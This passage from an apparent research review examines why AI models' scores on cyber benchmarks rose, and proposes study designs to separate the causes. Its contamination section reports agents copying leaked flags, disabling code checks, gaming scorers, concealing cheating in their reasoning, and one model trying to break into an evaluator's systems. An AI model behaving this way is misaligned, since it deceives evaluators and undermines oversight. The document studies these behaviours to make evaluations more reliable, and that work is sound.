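| None | 51.4% | 56.4% |
| Shortened | 60.2% | 58.2% |
| Full | 65.2% | 73.2% |

When the teacher had not seen the solution, keeping its full reasoning in the recordings raised the student's success by almost 17 points. The student apparently learned more when the examples included the thinking behind each command, although the longer recordings also gave it more text to learn from. The best teacher had to explore and recover from its own mistakes. Hints were useful in CTF-Dojo because they helped the teachers solve more challenges, whereas Normann and colleagues gave every student the same number of recordings, so the two results may not conflict.

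The result also makes the two explanations harder to separate. Training a model on security recordings that include full reasoning teaches it both security and reasoning. Under the definitions used for the frontier models, all of this training counts as security-specific, even though much of its benefit may come from the reasoning.

At small sizes, security training can matter more than general reasoning. Qwen3-14B with its thinking mode on succeeded in 51.7% of the privilege-escalation runs, far below the 79.2% that the 4-billion-parameter model reached after imitation training alone. On Cybench the two were closer. CTF-Dojo training took Qwen3-32B from two solved puzzles to seven, and so did turning on its thinking mode in the earlier risk assessment, though in a different scaffold. Combining the two changes could raise the score well above seven if they help with different puzzles, but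 would add little if they help with the same ones. Testing this properly would require giving the same security training to two versions of one model, only one of which had received reasoning training, and none of these studies did that.

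## Contamination, leaked answers and shortcuts

In all these training experiments, a correct flag counts as a sign of skill, but an agent can get a flag without solving the puzzle. The model may have memorised the solution in training or found it online during the test, or the evaluators may have left it in the test environment, for example in a file the agent can open.

Evaluators can stop a model from searching for answers online by cutting off its internet access, but they can't remove answers it has memorised. New puzzles avoid both problems, but a model can still get the flag without solving the puzzle if the flag is in a file on the test machine.

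### Copied solutions in government tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, searched its own test records for such cases. Hamin and Edelman presented the results in November 2025 and described two kinds of cheating. In solution contamination, the agent finds information during the test that gives away the answer. In grader gaming, it satisfies the scoring program without doing the intended task. Neither term covers solutions memorised in training.

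CAISI used language models to search the records, and people confirmed each successful case. The shares below are lower bounds, because the search may have missed some cases.

| Test | What the agents did | Share of runs solved this way |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Found flags or written solutions online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | Looked up later versions of the code | 0.1% |
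| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | Disabled checks in the code | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version | Crashed the server without using the intended flaw | 4.8% |

CAISI identified three Cybench cases for GPT-5 and one for o3. It found none for the other models, including the reasoning models R1, QwQ and o4-mini. Separately, it found that agents had discovered a solution string accidentally included in a Cybench configuration file. Every model tried to guess a flag on at least one puzzle, but no guess was right.

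The 0.3% is an average over all the models, so it understates the effect on GPT-5. If GPT-5 made one attempt at each of the 40 puzzles, three copied solutions would add at most 7.5 percentage points to its score. With five attempts per puzzle, they would add at most 1.5 points. The CVE-Bench problem was spread more evenly across models, and even GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, fooled the scoring program. Shortcuts used by both old and new models distort a comparison less because they raise both scores.

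Some of this cheating broke no stated rule. CAISI had not told agents that they couldn't look up Cybench flags, or that they had to use the specified flaw on CVE-Bench. *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes how CAISI rewrote those instructions. CAISI now runs coding tests offline and limits internet access in cyber tests to software installation and a list of approved websites. It kept some access because agents also used the internet legitimately, for example to read documentation. It also recommends that evaluators delete leftover answers, repair faulty scoring programs and check run records for broken rules.

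In *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) gave an existing CTF agent, D-CIPHER, a web search tool and had it begin each puzzle with a search. On 180 puzzles from NYU CTF Bench, its success rate within three attempts rose from 12.6% to 24.1%, averaged over GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. This amounts to about 62 more solutions across 540 model-puzzle pairs. The records contained 71 cheating attempts, and in 63 of them the agent copied the flag directly, so copying could account for the entire gain. In one case, the agent installed the benchmark's software package and read the flag from it.

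### Before and after the training cutoff

A memorised solution may not show up in the record of a run the way copying does, so researchers often look for memorisation indirectly. One method is to compare a model's scores on tasks that became public before and after its training cutoff, the date when its training data ends. If the model does better on the earlier tasks, it may have seen their solutions.

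Wang and colleagues made this comparison on CyberGym for four models. The last column, which is not among their figures, gives the largest drop in score after the cutoff that an ordinary 95% confidence interval allows.

| Model | Flaws public before the cutoff | Flaws public after the cutoff | Largest drop the data allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.9% (169 of 1,419) | 12.5% (11 of 88) | 6.5 points |
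| GPT-4.1 | 9.7% (133 of 1,365) | 5.6% (8 of 142) | 8.2 points |
| GPT-5, minimal effort | 7.7% (108 of 1,394) | 8.0% (9 of 113) | 5.0 points |
| o4-mini | 2.4% (33 of 1,365) | 2.8% (4 of 142) | 2.4 points |

None of the differences is statistically significant, and Wang and colleagues conclude that contamination had a limited impact. Three of the four models did slightly better on the newer flaws, which is reassuring. But the check is weak because so few flaws are recent. For every model, the data are consistent with a success rate on newer flaws that is less than half the rate on older ones. If GPT-4.1's true success rate fell from 10% before the cutoff to 5% after it, a sample of this size would miss the difference about half the time.

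Another result from the same study supports Wang and colleagues. Given only the code, GPT-4.1 reproduced 5 of the 142 newer flaws, or 3.5%, the same share as on the full set. They also argue that reproducing a flaw takes a long chain of reasoning that nobody has published. A model is therefore unlikely to recite a whole solution, though a memorised repair could still help it locate the flaw.

The older and newer flaws may also differ in difficulty. Wang and colleagues took most of the flaws from an existing collection that ends in July 2024 and gathered the 139 later ones themselves. If the later ones are easier, that could hide an effect of contamination.

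The method also can't be used on models whose training data extends past April 2025, when CyberGym's newest flaw became public, because evaluators have no later flaws for comparison. It therefore reveals little about the much higher CyberGym scores of 2026.

Live competitions can provide a steady supply of new puzzles. Lee and colleagues entered agents in five competitions in 2025, before anyone had published solutions to the puzzles. The agents solved 6.3% of the live puzzles, compared with 14.4% of the NYU CTF Bench puzzles, which date from 2017 to 2023. A rough index of competition difficulty suggested that the two groups were broadly comparable, but the researchers say they cannot separate the effects of difficulty and contamination.

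All three models scored 2.2 to 2.4 times higher on the old puzzles, and their ranking stayed the same. If contamination caused the gap, it inflated their scores by similar proportions and hardly affected comparisons between them. But all three have training data from after 2023. A model from 2020 could not have memorised solutions to the later puzzles, so a comparison between it and these three could be much more distorted.

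Lee and colleagues also instructed two of the models to use no pre-trained knowledge and rely only on reasoning. Successes fell from 49 to 35 out of 360, which they take as a sign of contamination. This evidence is weaker because a model can't switch off its memory on request, and the instruction might also lead it to avoid using ordinary security knowledge.

### Rewriting the puzzles

Researchers can also test for memorisation by changing a puzzle's appearance while keeping its flaw and solution the same. Honarvar, Gorzynski and colleagues (2026) did this in *Capture the Flags* with 16 puzzles written in Python, 14 from InterCode-CTF and two from Cybench. Their software produced 23 variants of each puzzle. They ran 13 model configurations five times on every version, for a total of 1,040 attempts for each type of change.

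| Version | Solved |
|---|---|
| Original | 98.0% |
| All names in the program replaced | 97.3% |
| Irrelevant comments added | 97.0% |
| Redundant loops added | 88.5% |
| Loops, conditions, functions and comments added together | 64.0% |
| Code scrambled by a separate tool, alone or with other changes | 23–29% |

A model that had memorised only the text of the programs should have struggled as soon as the names changed, but the models' performance barely changed. The larger falls are not good evidence of memorisation either, because the rewritten programs were also harder to read. The model ran out of tokens in 97.9% of the failures and submitted three wrong flags in only 1.1%. On the version with all four additions, the models ran almost twice as many commands as on the originals. They apparently kept working on the right problem but needed more than the 200,000 tokens allowed. Switching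 four of the models to high reasoning effort made little overall difference.

But a rewritten program still does the same thing, so the method of solution and the flag stay the same, and a model that recognised a puzzle from its description could still remember either. The puzzles were also very easy, and running the supplied program was enough to solve three of them. Models solve 98% of the originals, which leaves little room for memory to improve the score. Honarvar and colleagues give good evidence that models don't depend on the exact wording of easy puzzles, but the result may not extend to hard ones, where remembering a trick would help much more.

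### How agents got their flags

Researchers can also read the record of each run to see where the flag came from. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested six recent models on 240 challenges from four collections, including Cybench and InterCode-CTF. Two language models from different developers judged from the records whether the agent had demonstrated a genuine attack. Security researchers rechecked a sample and agreed with 93.5% of the "yes" verdicts and 86.7% of the "no" verdicts.

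The agents recovered 1,056 flags:

- In 72.9% of cases, the record showed the agent carrying out an attack that produced the flag.
- In 10.9%, the agent worked out the flag in its reasoning, and people confirmed that the derivation was sound.
- In the other 16.2%, neither kind of evidence supported the flag.

Only 17 of the unsupported flags were recalled from memory or looked up online, compared with 151 that appeared in the test environment without the agent having demonstrated an attack. Reviewers classed nine of the 17 as recalled, which leaves eight looked up. In one run, DeepSeek V4 Pro failed to download the file it needed, called the challenge "well-known" and produced the flag anyway. In another, Claude Opus 4.8 could not reach the target and found a written solution in the organisers' public code repository.

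The nine recalled flags probably understate contamination. If a model remembers how to solve a puzzle and then carries out the attack, the record looks like a genuine attack, so reading records catches copied flags more reliably than remembered methods. The records also have to be read in full, because a simple keyword search matched about 28% of the genuine attacks and 29% of the unsupported flags.

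Milner and colleagues found that the share of flags not backed by an observed attack varied widely between collections. It was 8.6% on CTFTiny and 31.0% on Cybench, although Cybench was the hardest collection for the agents. Excluding these flags lowered every model's score by 17.4 to 22.6 points, so the size of the correction depended far more on the test than on the model. This suggests that shortcuts may not greatly distort comparisons between models released at about the same time, though even small differences changed the order of some closely matched models. All six models were among the strongest available in 2026, so the study cannot show whether shortcuts have become more common since 2024.

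### Planted false leads

Golinelli, Drago and colleagues (2026) use "contamination" differently in *AgentLSD*, to mean misleading material deliberately added to a task. They planted fake flags, false hints and links to useless pages in web challenges without changing the real solution. An agent that accepts the first flag it sees will submit the fake one, while an agent that checks its evidence should eventually ignore it.

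The traps mostly wasted the agents' time. Agents that still found the real flag typically needed about 20 more turns and 2,000 more reasoning tokens. Gemma-4 31B kept almost all of its successes, but GPT-OSS 120B lost roughly half to two-thirds of its successes to the most damaging kinds of trap. A good score on an ordinary CTF task may therefore overstate how well an agent would cope with a network where defenders had planted decoys.

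The experiment's control runs are almost free of contamination, although they do not directly test for memorised solutions. Golinelli and colleagues wrote 11 new challenges, published nothing about them before the tests, turned off the agents' web search tools and generated a new flag for each run. In the control runs, which had no traps, six models captured 41% of the flags overall. GPT-5 did best, with 32 of 55. This shows that a reasoning model can solve many puzzles whose solutions it could neither remember nor look up. GPT-5 failed every run of two challenge types, race conditions and blind command injection. The challenge set has no results from before 2025, so these scores cannot show a trend.

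### Why the bias can grow

Newer models tend to have later training cutoffs, so their training data can include more of the published solutions. Better agents may also be better at finding leaked answers. The resulting errors can therefore favour newer models, whereas random errors would average out over many models and tasks. Contamination is an artefact in any single score, and it becomes a confounder when researchers compare releases, because it can rise at the same time as reasoning training.

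Suppose that a model solves a share *s* of the tasks through skill and has the answer to a share *a* of the rest, whether from memory or from a leak. Its score is then

score = *s* + (1 − *s*) · *a*

The table applies this to three invented models.

| | Solved through skill | Answers available for the rest | Measured score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20% | 5% | 24% |
| Newer model | 40% | 25% | 55% |
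| Newest model | 90% | 25% | 92.5% |

Between the first two models, skill rises by 20 points and the score by 31, so contamination exaggerates the progress by more than half. Between the second and third, skill rises by 50 points but the score by only 37.5, because the newest model can solve most of the tasks without help from contamination. The gap between score and skill can therefore grow for several generations and then shrink as models approach a perfect score.

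Some evidence suggests that newer agents are better at finding leaked answers. On Cybench, CAISI saw only o3 and GPT-5 succeed in finding them, and GPT-5 succeeded more often than its predecessor. NIST, which published the audit, warns that cheating could become a larger threat if more capable models also get better at finding new ways to cheat.

The British institute's results do not show the same trend. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it examined tried to cheat on its cyber tests, but that more capable models did not do so more often. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the share of runs with an attempt:

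| Model | Runs with a cheating attempt |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

AISI concludes that the details of a model's training strongly affect how often it tries to cheat. But a more capable model could try equally often and succeed more often. In one misconfigured test that was impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's systems. AISI believes the attempt could have worked if those systems had been less secure.

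Cheating is also hard to catch by asking models about it. Models described their attempts as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating. AISI therefore reviews the records by hand before it publishes capability results, and to its knowledge no successful cheating has inflated them. Copied answers are thus an unlikely explanation for the rise in AISI's scores, though the review may miss solutions that a model remembers.

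### Private tasks and unknown flaws

The best reply to the contamination argument is that models have also improved on tasks with no published answers to memorise. Scores have risen on the private tasks that AISI and Irregular use, including AISI's Zero Energy range, which has no planted route to the goal.

Previously unknown flaws in real software are even better evidence, because nobody has reported or repaired them. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 on the latest versions of 431 open-source projects, with the same scaffold and no descriptions of what to look for. GPT-4.1 found seven unknown flaws, and GPT-5, at high reasoning effort, found 22. Four flaws were common to both, which leaves 18 found only by GPT-5 and three found only by GPT-4.1, a gap that chance would rarely produce.

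GPT-5 found about three times as many unknown flaws as GPT-4.1, but scored only a little over twice as high on the known flaws in CyberGym. If memorised solutions had produced most of GPT-5's lead on the known flaws, the lead should have shrunk on unknown ones, but it grew. This is a weak test of the bias from later training cutoffs, because the two models' cutoffs are only a few months apart. GPT-5 had reasoning training and GPT-4.1 did not, so the comparison is also relevant to whether reasoning training explains the rise in scores, though the models differ in many other ways.

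The results for Mythos Preview suggest a much larger improvement. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) calls the model's ability to turn flaws into working attacks a "step-change" over earlier models. *Anthropic’s new AI model finds and exploits zero-days across every major OS* (Help Net Security) reports that it found unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Memorised solutions can't explain those finds. But the number of finds doesn't give a growth rate, because it depends on how many projects the model searched and how much computation its users paid for.

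The reply therefore supports the claim that models have become much better at cyber tasks, but not the exact size of the gains on public tests. Some of those gains remain even after a harsh correction. Anthropic's Cybench score rose from 35.9% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 76.5% with Sonnet 4.5. Milner and colleagues found that 31% of solutions on Cybench were unsupported. If that share applied to the newer model and none of the older model's solutions were unsupported, the newer model's corrected score would be about 53%, and the gain would shrink from 41 points to 17. The real correction is probably smaller, since the older model would have found some exposed flags too, but it could be larger if the newer model had also memorised methods.

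The reply does not rule out most of the other rival explanations. Training on security tasks, a better scaffold or a larger budget would also improve a model's results on private puzzles and unknown flaws. The reply also does little to show that progress sped up when reasoning models arrived, because AISI's published results on its harder puzzles start too late to show the earlier pace.

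## Study designs that could separate the causes

Private puzzles and newly discovered flaws show that models have become better at cyber tasks, but not which change made them better. To find out, researchers would have to vary one suspected cause while keeping the others fixed. Seven designs could do this at least partly. Some need a developer's computing budget, while others need only access to finished models.

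### Eight versions of one model

In a factorial experiment, researchers would make eight versions of one base model, covering every combination of giving or withholding reasoning training, tool-use training and security training. All eight would attempt the same unpublished cyber tasks with the same scaffold and token budget. They would also share their initial training, so differences in code data, scaffold or budget could not explain a gap between their scores.

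The researchers would estimate the effect of reasoning training by averaging four comparisons, each between two versions of the model that differ only in that training. The separate comparisons would show whether the effect grows when the model has also practised with tools or on security tasks. Reasoning training should cover only mathematics and code without tools, so that it doesn't overlap with the tool-use treatment. Every version also needs the same short lesson in the scaffold's command format. A version that misses a treatment could practise something neutral instead, so that all eight get the same amount of training.

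The closest precedent is an arithmetic study by Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. They trained models with 100 million parameters from scratch on generated problems, and varied the initial training, an intermediate stage and the reinforcement learning separately. With equal computation, models given both the intermediate stage and reinforcement learning did 10.8% better on the hardest problems than models given reinforcement learning alone. *Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025) likewise varies the amount of reasoning data in initial training and in later fine-tuning.

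Zhang, Neubig and Yue also tested whether models could solve familiar kinds of problem in an unfamiliar setting. Reinforcement learning helped when simple examples from that setting made up at least 1% of the initial training data, and failed when they made up 0.1% or none. If security works the same way, reasoning training could look useless in a base model trained on almost no security text and powerful in one trained on a little. The experiment therefore needs at least two base models whose initial data contain different amounts of security text.

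A developer could run these experiments at full scale, and university groups could run them on small open-weight models, which are cheap to train. The main risk is an unfair choice of how much of each kind of training to give. Comparing ten thousand steps of reasoning training with a few hundred security recordings would mostly show that more training has a larger effect, so each kind should be tested in at least two amounts. Small models may also fail nearly every task regardless of their training, which would hide all the effects.

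The versions could also differ in how familiar they are with the kind of task in the test. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues removed such differences by giving every model the same practice. To check the method, they first created a gap in scores by training only some of the older models on the test's kind of question. The gap disappeared when they gave all of the older models that practice.

Wang and Heckel (2026) adapted the idea to reasoning models in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*. Variants of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with further training scored 27 points higher on average than the base model. Wang and Heckel then gave every model a short round of reinforcement learning, first on one solved example and then on the test's own questions without their answers. In the second stage, an answer earned a reward if it matched the model's most frequent answer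 to that question. The gap almost vanished, though a variant that had learned from DeepSeek-R1 kept a lead.

They conclude that much of the original gap reflected familiarity with the task. But the extra round was reinforcement learning on mathematics, so it may have given the base model some of the training whose effect was being tested. Practice on CTF tasks would cause the same problem in a cyber study, because it is also security training. It would be safer to teach all eight versions only the command format.

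### Checkpoints along one reasoning run

Developers save copies of a model at intervals during training. If a reinforcement learning run contains only mathematics and code, researchers can give each saved copy the same cyber tasks and plot a dose-response curve of cyber score against training steps. The initial training data, scaffold and budget are the same at every point, so they can't explain a change in the score. If the cyber score stays flat while the mathematics score climbs, reasoning training probably doesn't raise cyber scores, at least in that model.

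This may be the cheapest informative study for a developer, because the developer has already done the training. Outside researchers need published checkpoints or must do their own training run.

Scores that rise with more reasoning training can still have other causes. The first steps may mostly teach the model to format its answers, as they did in Muzsai and colleagues' experiment, so an early jump is weak evidence of better security skill. Later checkpoints tend to produce longer outputs, which a tight token limit would cut off. Many current runs also combine reasoning with tool use, so the amount of training in both rises together. A parallel run on neutral tasks would show how much of the rise comes from reinforcement learning of any kind.

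The slope also depends on the model the run starts from. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained chess models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, then on worked reasoning, and finally by reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. Models with longer initial training improved faster during reinforcement learning and ended higher. A flat curve from one weak base model would therefore be little evidence against reasoning training as a cause of the rise in scores.

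### Old and new models in old and new scaffolds

Outside researchers can test how much of the rise came from scaffolds without training any models. They run models from before and after the arrival of reasoning training in scaffolds from both periods, giving every combination the same tasks and budget. If a 2024 model in a 2026 scaffold does nearly as well as a 2026 model in the same scaffold, most of the rise came from the scaffold. If the newer scaffold hardly improves the 2024 model's score, the difference lies in the models, but this design cannot show which part of their training produced it.

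Starace (2026) ran such a comparison in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, testing five models in three scaffolds on 139 general assistant questions, which involve web research and reading files. He gave each model three attempts per question and registered his predictions in advance. On the harder questions, changing only the scaffold moved Claude Opus 4.7's score by 28 points. He had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold, but on these questions the strongest of the three Anthropic models gained the most from the more structured scaffolds.

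His study also shows how the design can go wrong. A software fault stopped many of the runs in those scaffolds, and the 28-point gap excludes them. Counting them as failures halves the gap to 14 points. The simplest scaffold also had a different browsing tool from the other two, which may explain part of the gap.

Two scaffolds are too few. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed results from 22 agent benchmarks and asked how far a ranking would survive a change of tasks and scaffolds. They measure this as a reliability between 0 and 1:

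reliability = *M* / (*M* + *T*/*n_t* + *S*/*n_s* + *E*/(*n_t* · *n_s*))

Here *M* is the variance of the lasting differences between models, *T* and *S* are the variances that arise because some models suit particular tasks or particular scaffolds, and *E* is the remaining noise. The numbers of tasks and scaffolds are *n_t* and *n_s*. As tasks are added, the terms containing *T* and *E* shrink toward zero, but *S*/*n_s* stays the same. If *M* is 1 and *S* is 0.5, a study with two scaffolds cannot exceed a reliability of 0.80, however many tasks it uses. Five scaffolds raise the limit to 0.91.

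In the real data, rankings of fixed combinations of model and scaffold had reliabilities of 0.935 to 0.994, while rankings of the models themselves had reliabilities of only 0.148 to 0.841. Adding unlimited tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.097. A leaderboard that is useful for choosing which complete system to buy can therefore be a poor guide to which model is better.

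Researchers should publish the score of every combination, because averages can hide large effects in opposite directions. In *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), the type of scaffold explains only 0.5% of the variation in 60,112 safety test outcomes, but the paper warns that this average is a poor guide to a scaffold's effect in a particular case. How much of a result is attributed to the AI model and how much to the scaffold also depends on the statistical model used. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) compares eight statistical models before choosing one.

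Comparing models at a single token budget can also mislead, because newer models gain more from extra tokens. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* reports that no tested model solved The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a cap of 10 million would have made them all look equally incapable of finishing it. The comparison should therefore cover several budgets. It also requires access to old models, which developers often withdraw.

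### Training without security text

Researchers can train two models from scratch on equal amounts of data, with security material removed from one model's data, and then give both the same reasoning training. If the filtered model does almost as well on cyber tasks, general reasoning and coding are enough to do most of what the other model can. If it does much worse, the security material matters, either by itself or because reasoning training builds on it.

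In a precedent from biology, *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. Their strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list linked to biological threats, about 8% of the initial data. The models trained on the filtered data knew far less about the removed subject and did no better than chance on questions without answer options. They showed no noticeable loss of general ability.

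A security filter would be harder to build, because bug reports, repairs and manuals teach ordinary programming as well as security. A strict filter could therefore lower cyber scores by making the model a worse programmer, which a test of ordinary coding would reveal. A loose filter would leave some security material in the data, and even a small amount may be enough for later training to build on, as 1% was in the arithmetic experiment.

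Tools can also undo the filtering. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still answer questions about the removed subject when given the relevant passage. A cyber agent could look up missing facts in the documentation on a test machine. Evaluators should run the test both with and without reference material, since the difference would show whether the model lacks facts or the skill to use them.

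Only developers and well-funded open research groups can afford this design at a useful scale. O'Brien and colleagues tested their models on single questions and did not train them to act as agents, so a cyber version would need to add agent training and tests on multi-step tasks. A cheaper variant would remove security tasks only from the later stages of training.

### Private tasks written after the cutoff

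New private tasks can rule out memorised solutions, but they cannot separate the other explanations. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that developers cannot detect contamination by watching training, because a contaminated model and an improving one look the same on all the usual training measures. Detecting it requires an outside check, such as a test written after the developer collected the training data.

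In most before-and-after comparisons, the new tasks may be easier or harder than the old ones. Random assignment would solve this. An institute could write 200 tasks at once, publish a randomly chosen half with solutions, and keep the other half private. Both halves would be equally hard on average, so if models trained a year later did better on the published half, the difference would estimate the effect of publication. The institute could check that the halves were equally hard by testing models from before the release on both.

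Variants of existing puzzles take less work to make than new ones, and Honarvar and colleagues confirmed automatically that each of theirs could still be solved. But a model could still solve a variant using a method it remembers from the original. Private tasks also become less reliable with use. Evaluators expose a task whenever they run it on a developer's servers, so they need an agreement that the developer will not train on the records. Repeated use can also lead developers to tune their systems to a test without seeing its answers, a risk that *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026) describes for leaderboards in general.

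### Tasks that should move and tasks that should not

A comparison task is one that some of the suspected causes should affect and others should not. One example is answering security questions from memory, without tools. If a developer has added much more security material, the new model should correctly answer more questions about definitions, product flaws and protocols. Reasoning training should add little, because a model can't work out a fact that was missing from its training data. On logic puzzles, reasoning training should raise scores and extra security material should add little. Scores on long office tasks on a computer, with no security content, should rise mainly with tool-use training.

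Anyone with access to the models can run such tests, and the pattern across them is more informative than any single score. Tu and colleagues used a comparison task to check their evidence of contamination in Qwen models. When asked to complete factual questions instead of old mathematics problems, the Qwen models had no consistent advantage, which suggests that they had memorised the mathematics tests rather than just being good at completing text.

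Comparative psychologists have long considered an animal's previous training and its familiarity with the apparatus before crediting it with an ability. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019) describes this practice and explains that a battery of tests gives a profile that is harder to misread than one success.

The design fails if the comparison task doesn't measure what it is meant to. Multiple-choice questions are risky because a model can often guess the answer from the options. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scored 46% on a biology test with four options per question. A model that reasons better may also be better at such guessing, which would raise its score without any gain in knowledge.

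A recall test should use several question formats, because a model can become competent at them at different points in training. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026), a model became competent at completing factual statements after 70,000 training steps, at multiple-choice questions after 99,000, and at a negated form of those questions only after 868,000.

### Developers that switched at different times

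OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and Anthropic followed with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February. Economists would use such a staggered start for a difference-in-differences estimate:

effect = (change at the developer that switched) − (change over the same months at one that had not)

If the first developer's cyber score rose from 10% to 25% and the other's from 10% to 14%, the estimated effect of reasoning training would be 15 − 4 = 11 points. Improvements that raised both scores equally, including better public scaffolds, cancel out. The estimate is valid only if the two scores would have risen by the same amount without reasoning training.

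Outsiders could try this with old models and a fixed test, but they would have little data. This is because the gaps last only about five months, and few developers released more than one or two leading models in that time.

A late adopter that trains on the outputs of another company's reasoning model has already received part of the treatment. And if a developer introduced tool-use training together with reasoning training, the estimate combines the effects of both. The number of developers limits the estimate's precision, even if each releases many models, because models from one company share data and methods. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues handled a similar problem by treating each model family as one group when calculating margins of error.

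### What each explanation predicts

The table shows the expected result if a single explanation accounted for the whole rise. "More code data" also covers other improvements in initial training, such as a larger model.

| Design | Reasoning training | Tool-use training | Security training | More code data | Scaffold or budget | Contamination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight versions | Higher with reasoning training | Higher with tool-use training | Higher with security training | All equal | All equal | All equal |
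| Reasoning checkpoints | Score rises | Flat | Flat | Flat | Flat | Flat |
| Models crossed with scaffolds | New model ahead | New model ahead | New model ahead | New model ahead | New scaffold or budget ahead | New model ahead |
| Security text removed | Little change | Little change | Score falls | Little change | Little change | Score falls |
| New private tasks | Gain remains | Gain remains | Gain remains | Gain remains | Gain remains | Gain shrinks |
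| Security recall without tools | Flat | Flat | Rises | Slight rise | Flat | Rises on published questions |
| Staggered adoption | Early adopters rise first | The same, if adopted together | No link to the date | No link to the date | No link to the date | No link to the date |

Several explanations predict the same result under a given design. Removing security text from the training data would lower the score whether the model had learned security from that text or memorised written solutions in it. Five explanations predict the same result when each model is tested with each scaffold. A staggered adoption design cannot separate the effect of reasoning training from that of tool-use training introduced at the same time.

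The three rows for the eight versions, the crossed models and scaffolds, and the new private tasks together distinguish all six explanations, though no single row does. If the eight versions score alike, the new model leads in every scaffold, and the gain persists on the private tasks, more code data is the remaining explanation. Several causes probably contributed, so researchers should expect mixtures of these patterns and report the size of each effect.

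### How many tasks a study needs

Many cyber tests are too small for these comparisons. If a model solves half of *n* independent tasks, the standard error of its score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / *n*). Cybench has 40 tasks, which gives a standard error of 7.9 percentage points, so a measured 50% is compatible with a true rate from about 35% to 65%.

Suppose that reasoning training raises the success rate from 50% to 60%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, each arm of the study needs

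*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.1² ≈ 384 tasks

A slightly more exact formula gives 388 tasks per arm, so about 390 is a sensible target. Smaller effects require many more tasks. Detecting a rise of 20 points takes about 90 per arm, while detecting a rise of 5 points takes about 1,560.

Pairing, in which both versions attempt the same tasks, reduces the number of tasks needed because differences in difficulty largely cancel. Suppose that 15% of the tasks are solved only by the trained version and 5% only by the other. The difference per task then has a variance of 0.20 − 0.10² = 0.19 instead of 0.49, and about 150 tasks are enough.

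Averaging repeated runs reduces the error from chance variation between attempts. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine models 20 times each on mathematics tests and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs. On tests of 30 or 40 questions, a single question moves the score by 2.5 to 3.3 points. They recommend at least ten runs on such tests.

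But repeats cannot show how a model would do on tasks that are not in the test. Imagine a test on which a model solves half of the tasks 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time:

| Tasks | Runs per task | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 40 | 7.9 points |
| 40 | 10 | 400 | 6.5 points |
| 40 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 6.3 points |
| 400 | 1 | 400 | 2.5 points |

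Ten runs of every task barely help, while the same number of runs on new tasks cuts the error by more than two-thirds.

Repeated runs help more in a paired study. If 0.15 of the 0.19 variance in the earlier example comes from luck and 0.04 from real differences in how much each task benefits, running each task five times reduces the number of tasks needed from about 150 to 55. No number of runs reduces it below about 31. The 55-task study takes more runs in total, 275 per version instead of 150, so it is worthwhile when tasks are hard to write but easy to run.

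Tasks must also be independent. Honarvar and colleagues' 16 puzzles, each in 24 versions, make 384 items, but these would carry only about as much information as 31 separate puzzles if results on two versions of the same puzzle had a correlation of 0.5. Analysts should therefore resample whole tasks, with all their runs, when they calculate margins of error, as Starace did.

Detecting an interaction, such as a larger effect of reasoning training when tool-use training is present, takes about four times as many tasks as detecting an average effect of the same size. Researchers also need to run each training recipe more than once, because the same recipe can produce models with different scores by chance. If scores from repeated runs have a standard deviation of 3 points, a comparison of two recipes with one run each has a standard error of at least 4.2 points, even with unlimited tasks.

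### Small models and merged training

Experiments on small open models may not apply to frontier models. A small model may lack the knowledge that reasoning training would help it use, so a null result could be due to the model's size. A gain could also mislead if it comes from fixing faults that large models don't have.

Researchers can test this by repeating the experiment at several model sizes and checking whether the effect changes steadily. Some patterns do persist across sizes. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that the effect of equal practice held in models from 70 million to 70 billion parameters, and Shen and colleagues found their chess pattern again in a mathematics model with 1 billion parameters. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) uses the way smaller models respond to fine-tuning to predict when larger ones will acquire an ability.

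None of this evidence comes from cyber tasks, and models with a billion parameters are still far smaller than frontier models. But some open models are larger, and the best are only months behind closed ones, so the largest can stand in for recent closed models if someone pays for the training. Ideally, developers would run the eight-version experiment on smaller models from their own production line.

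The other objection is that the parts of frontier training are now too mixed together to study separately. Developers combine reasoning, tool use and other tasks in one run, and a single exercise may belong to several categories. For example, repairing a memory error in a large program involves coding, tool use and arguably security.

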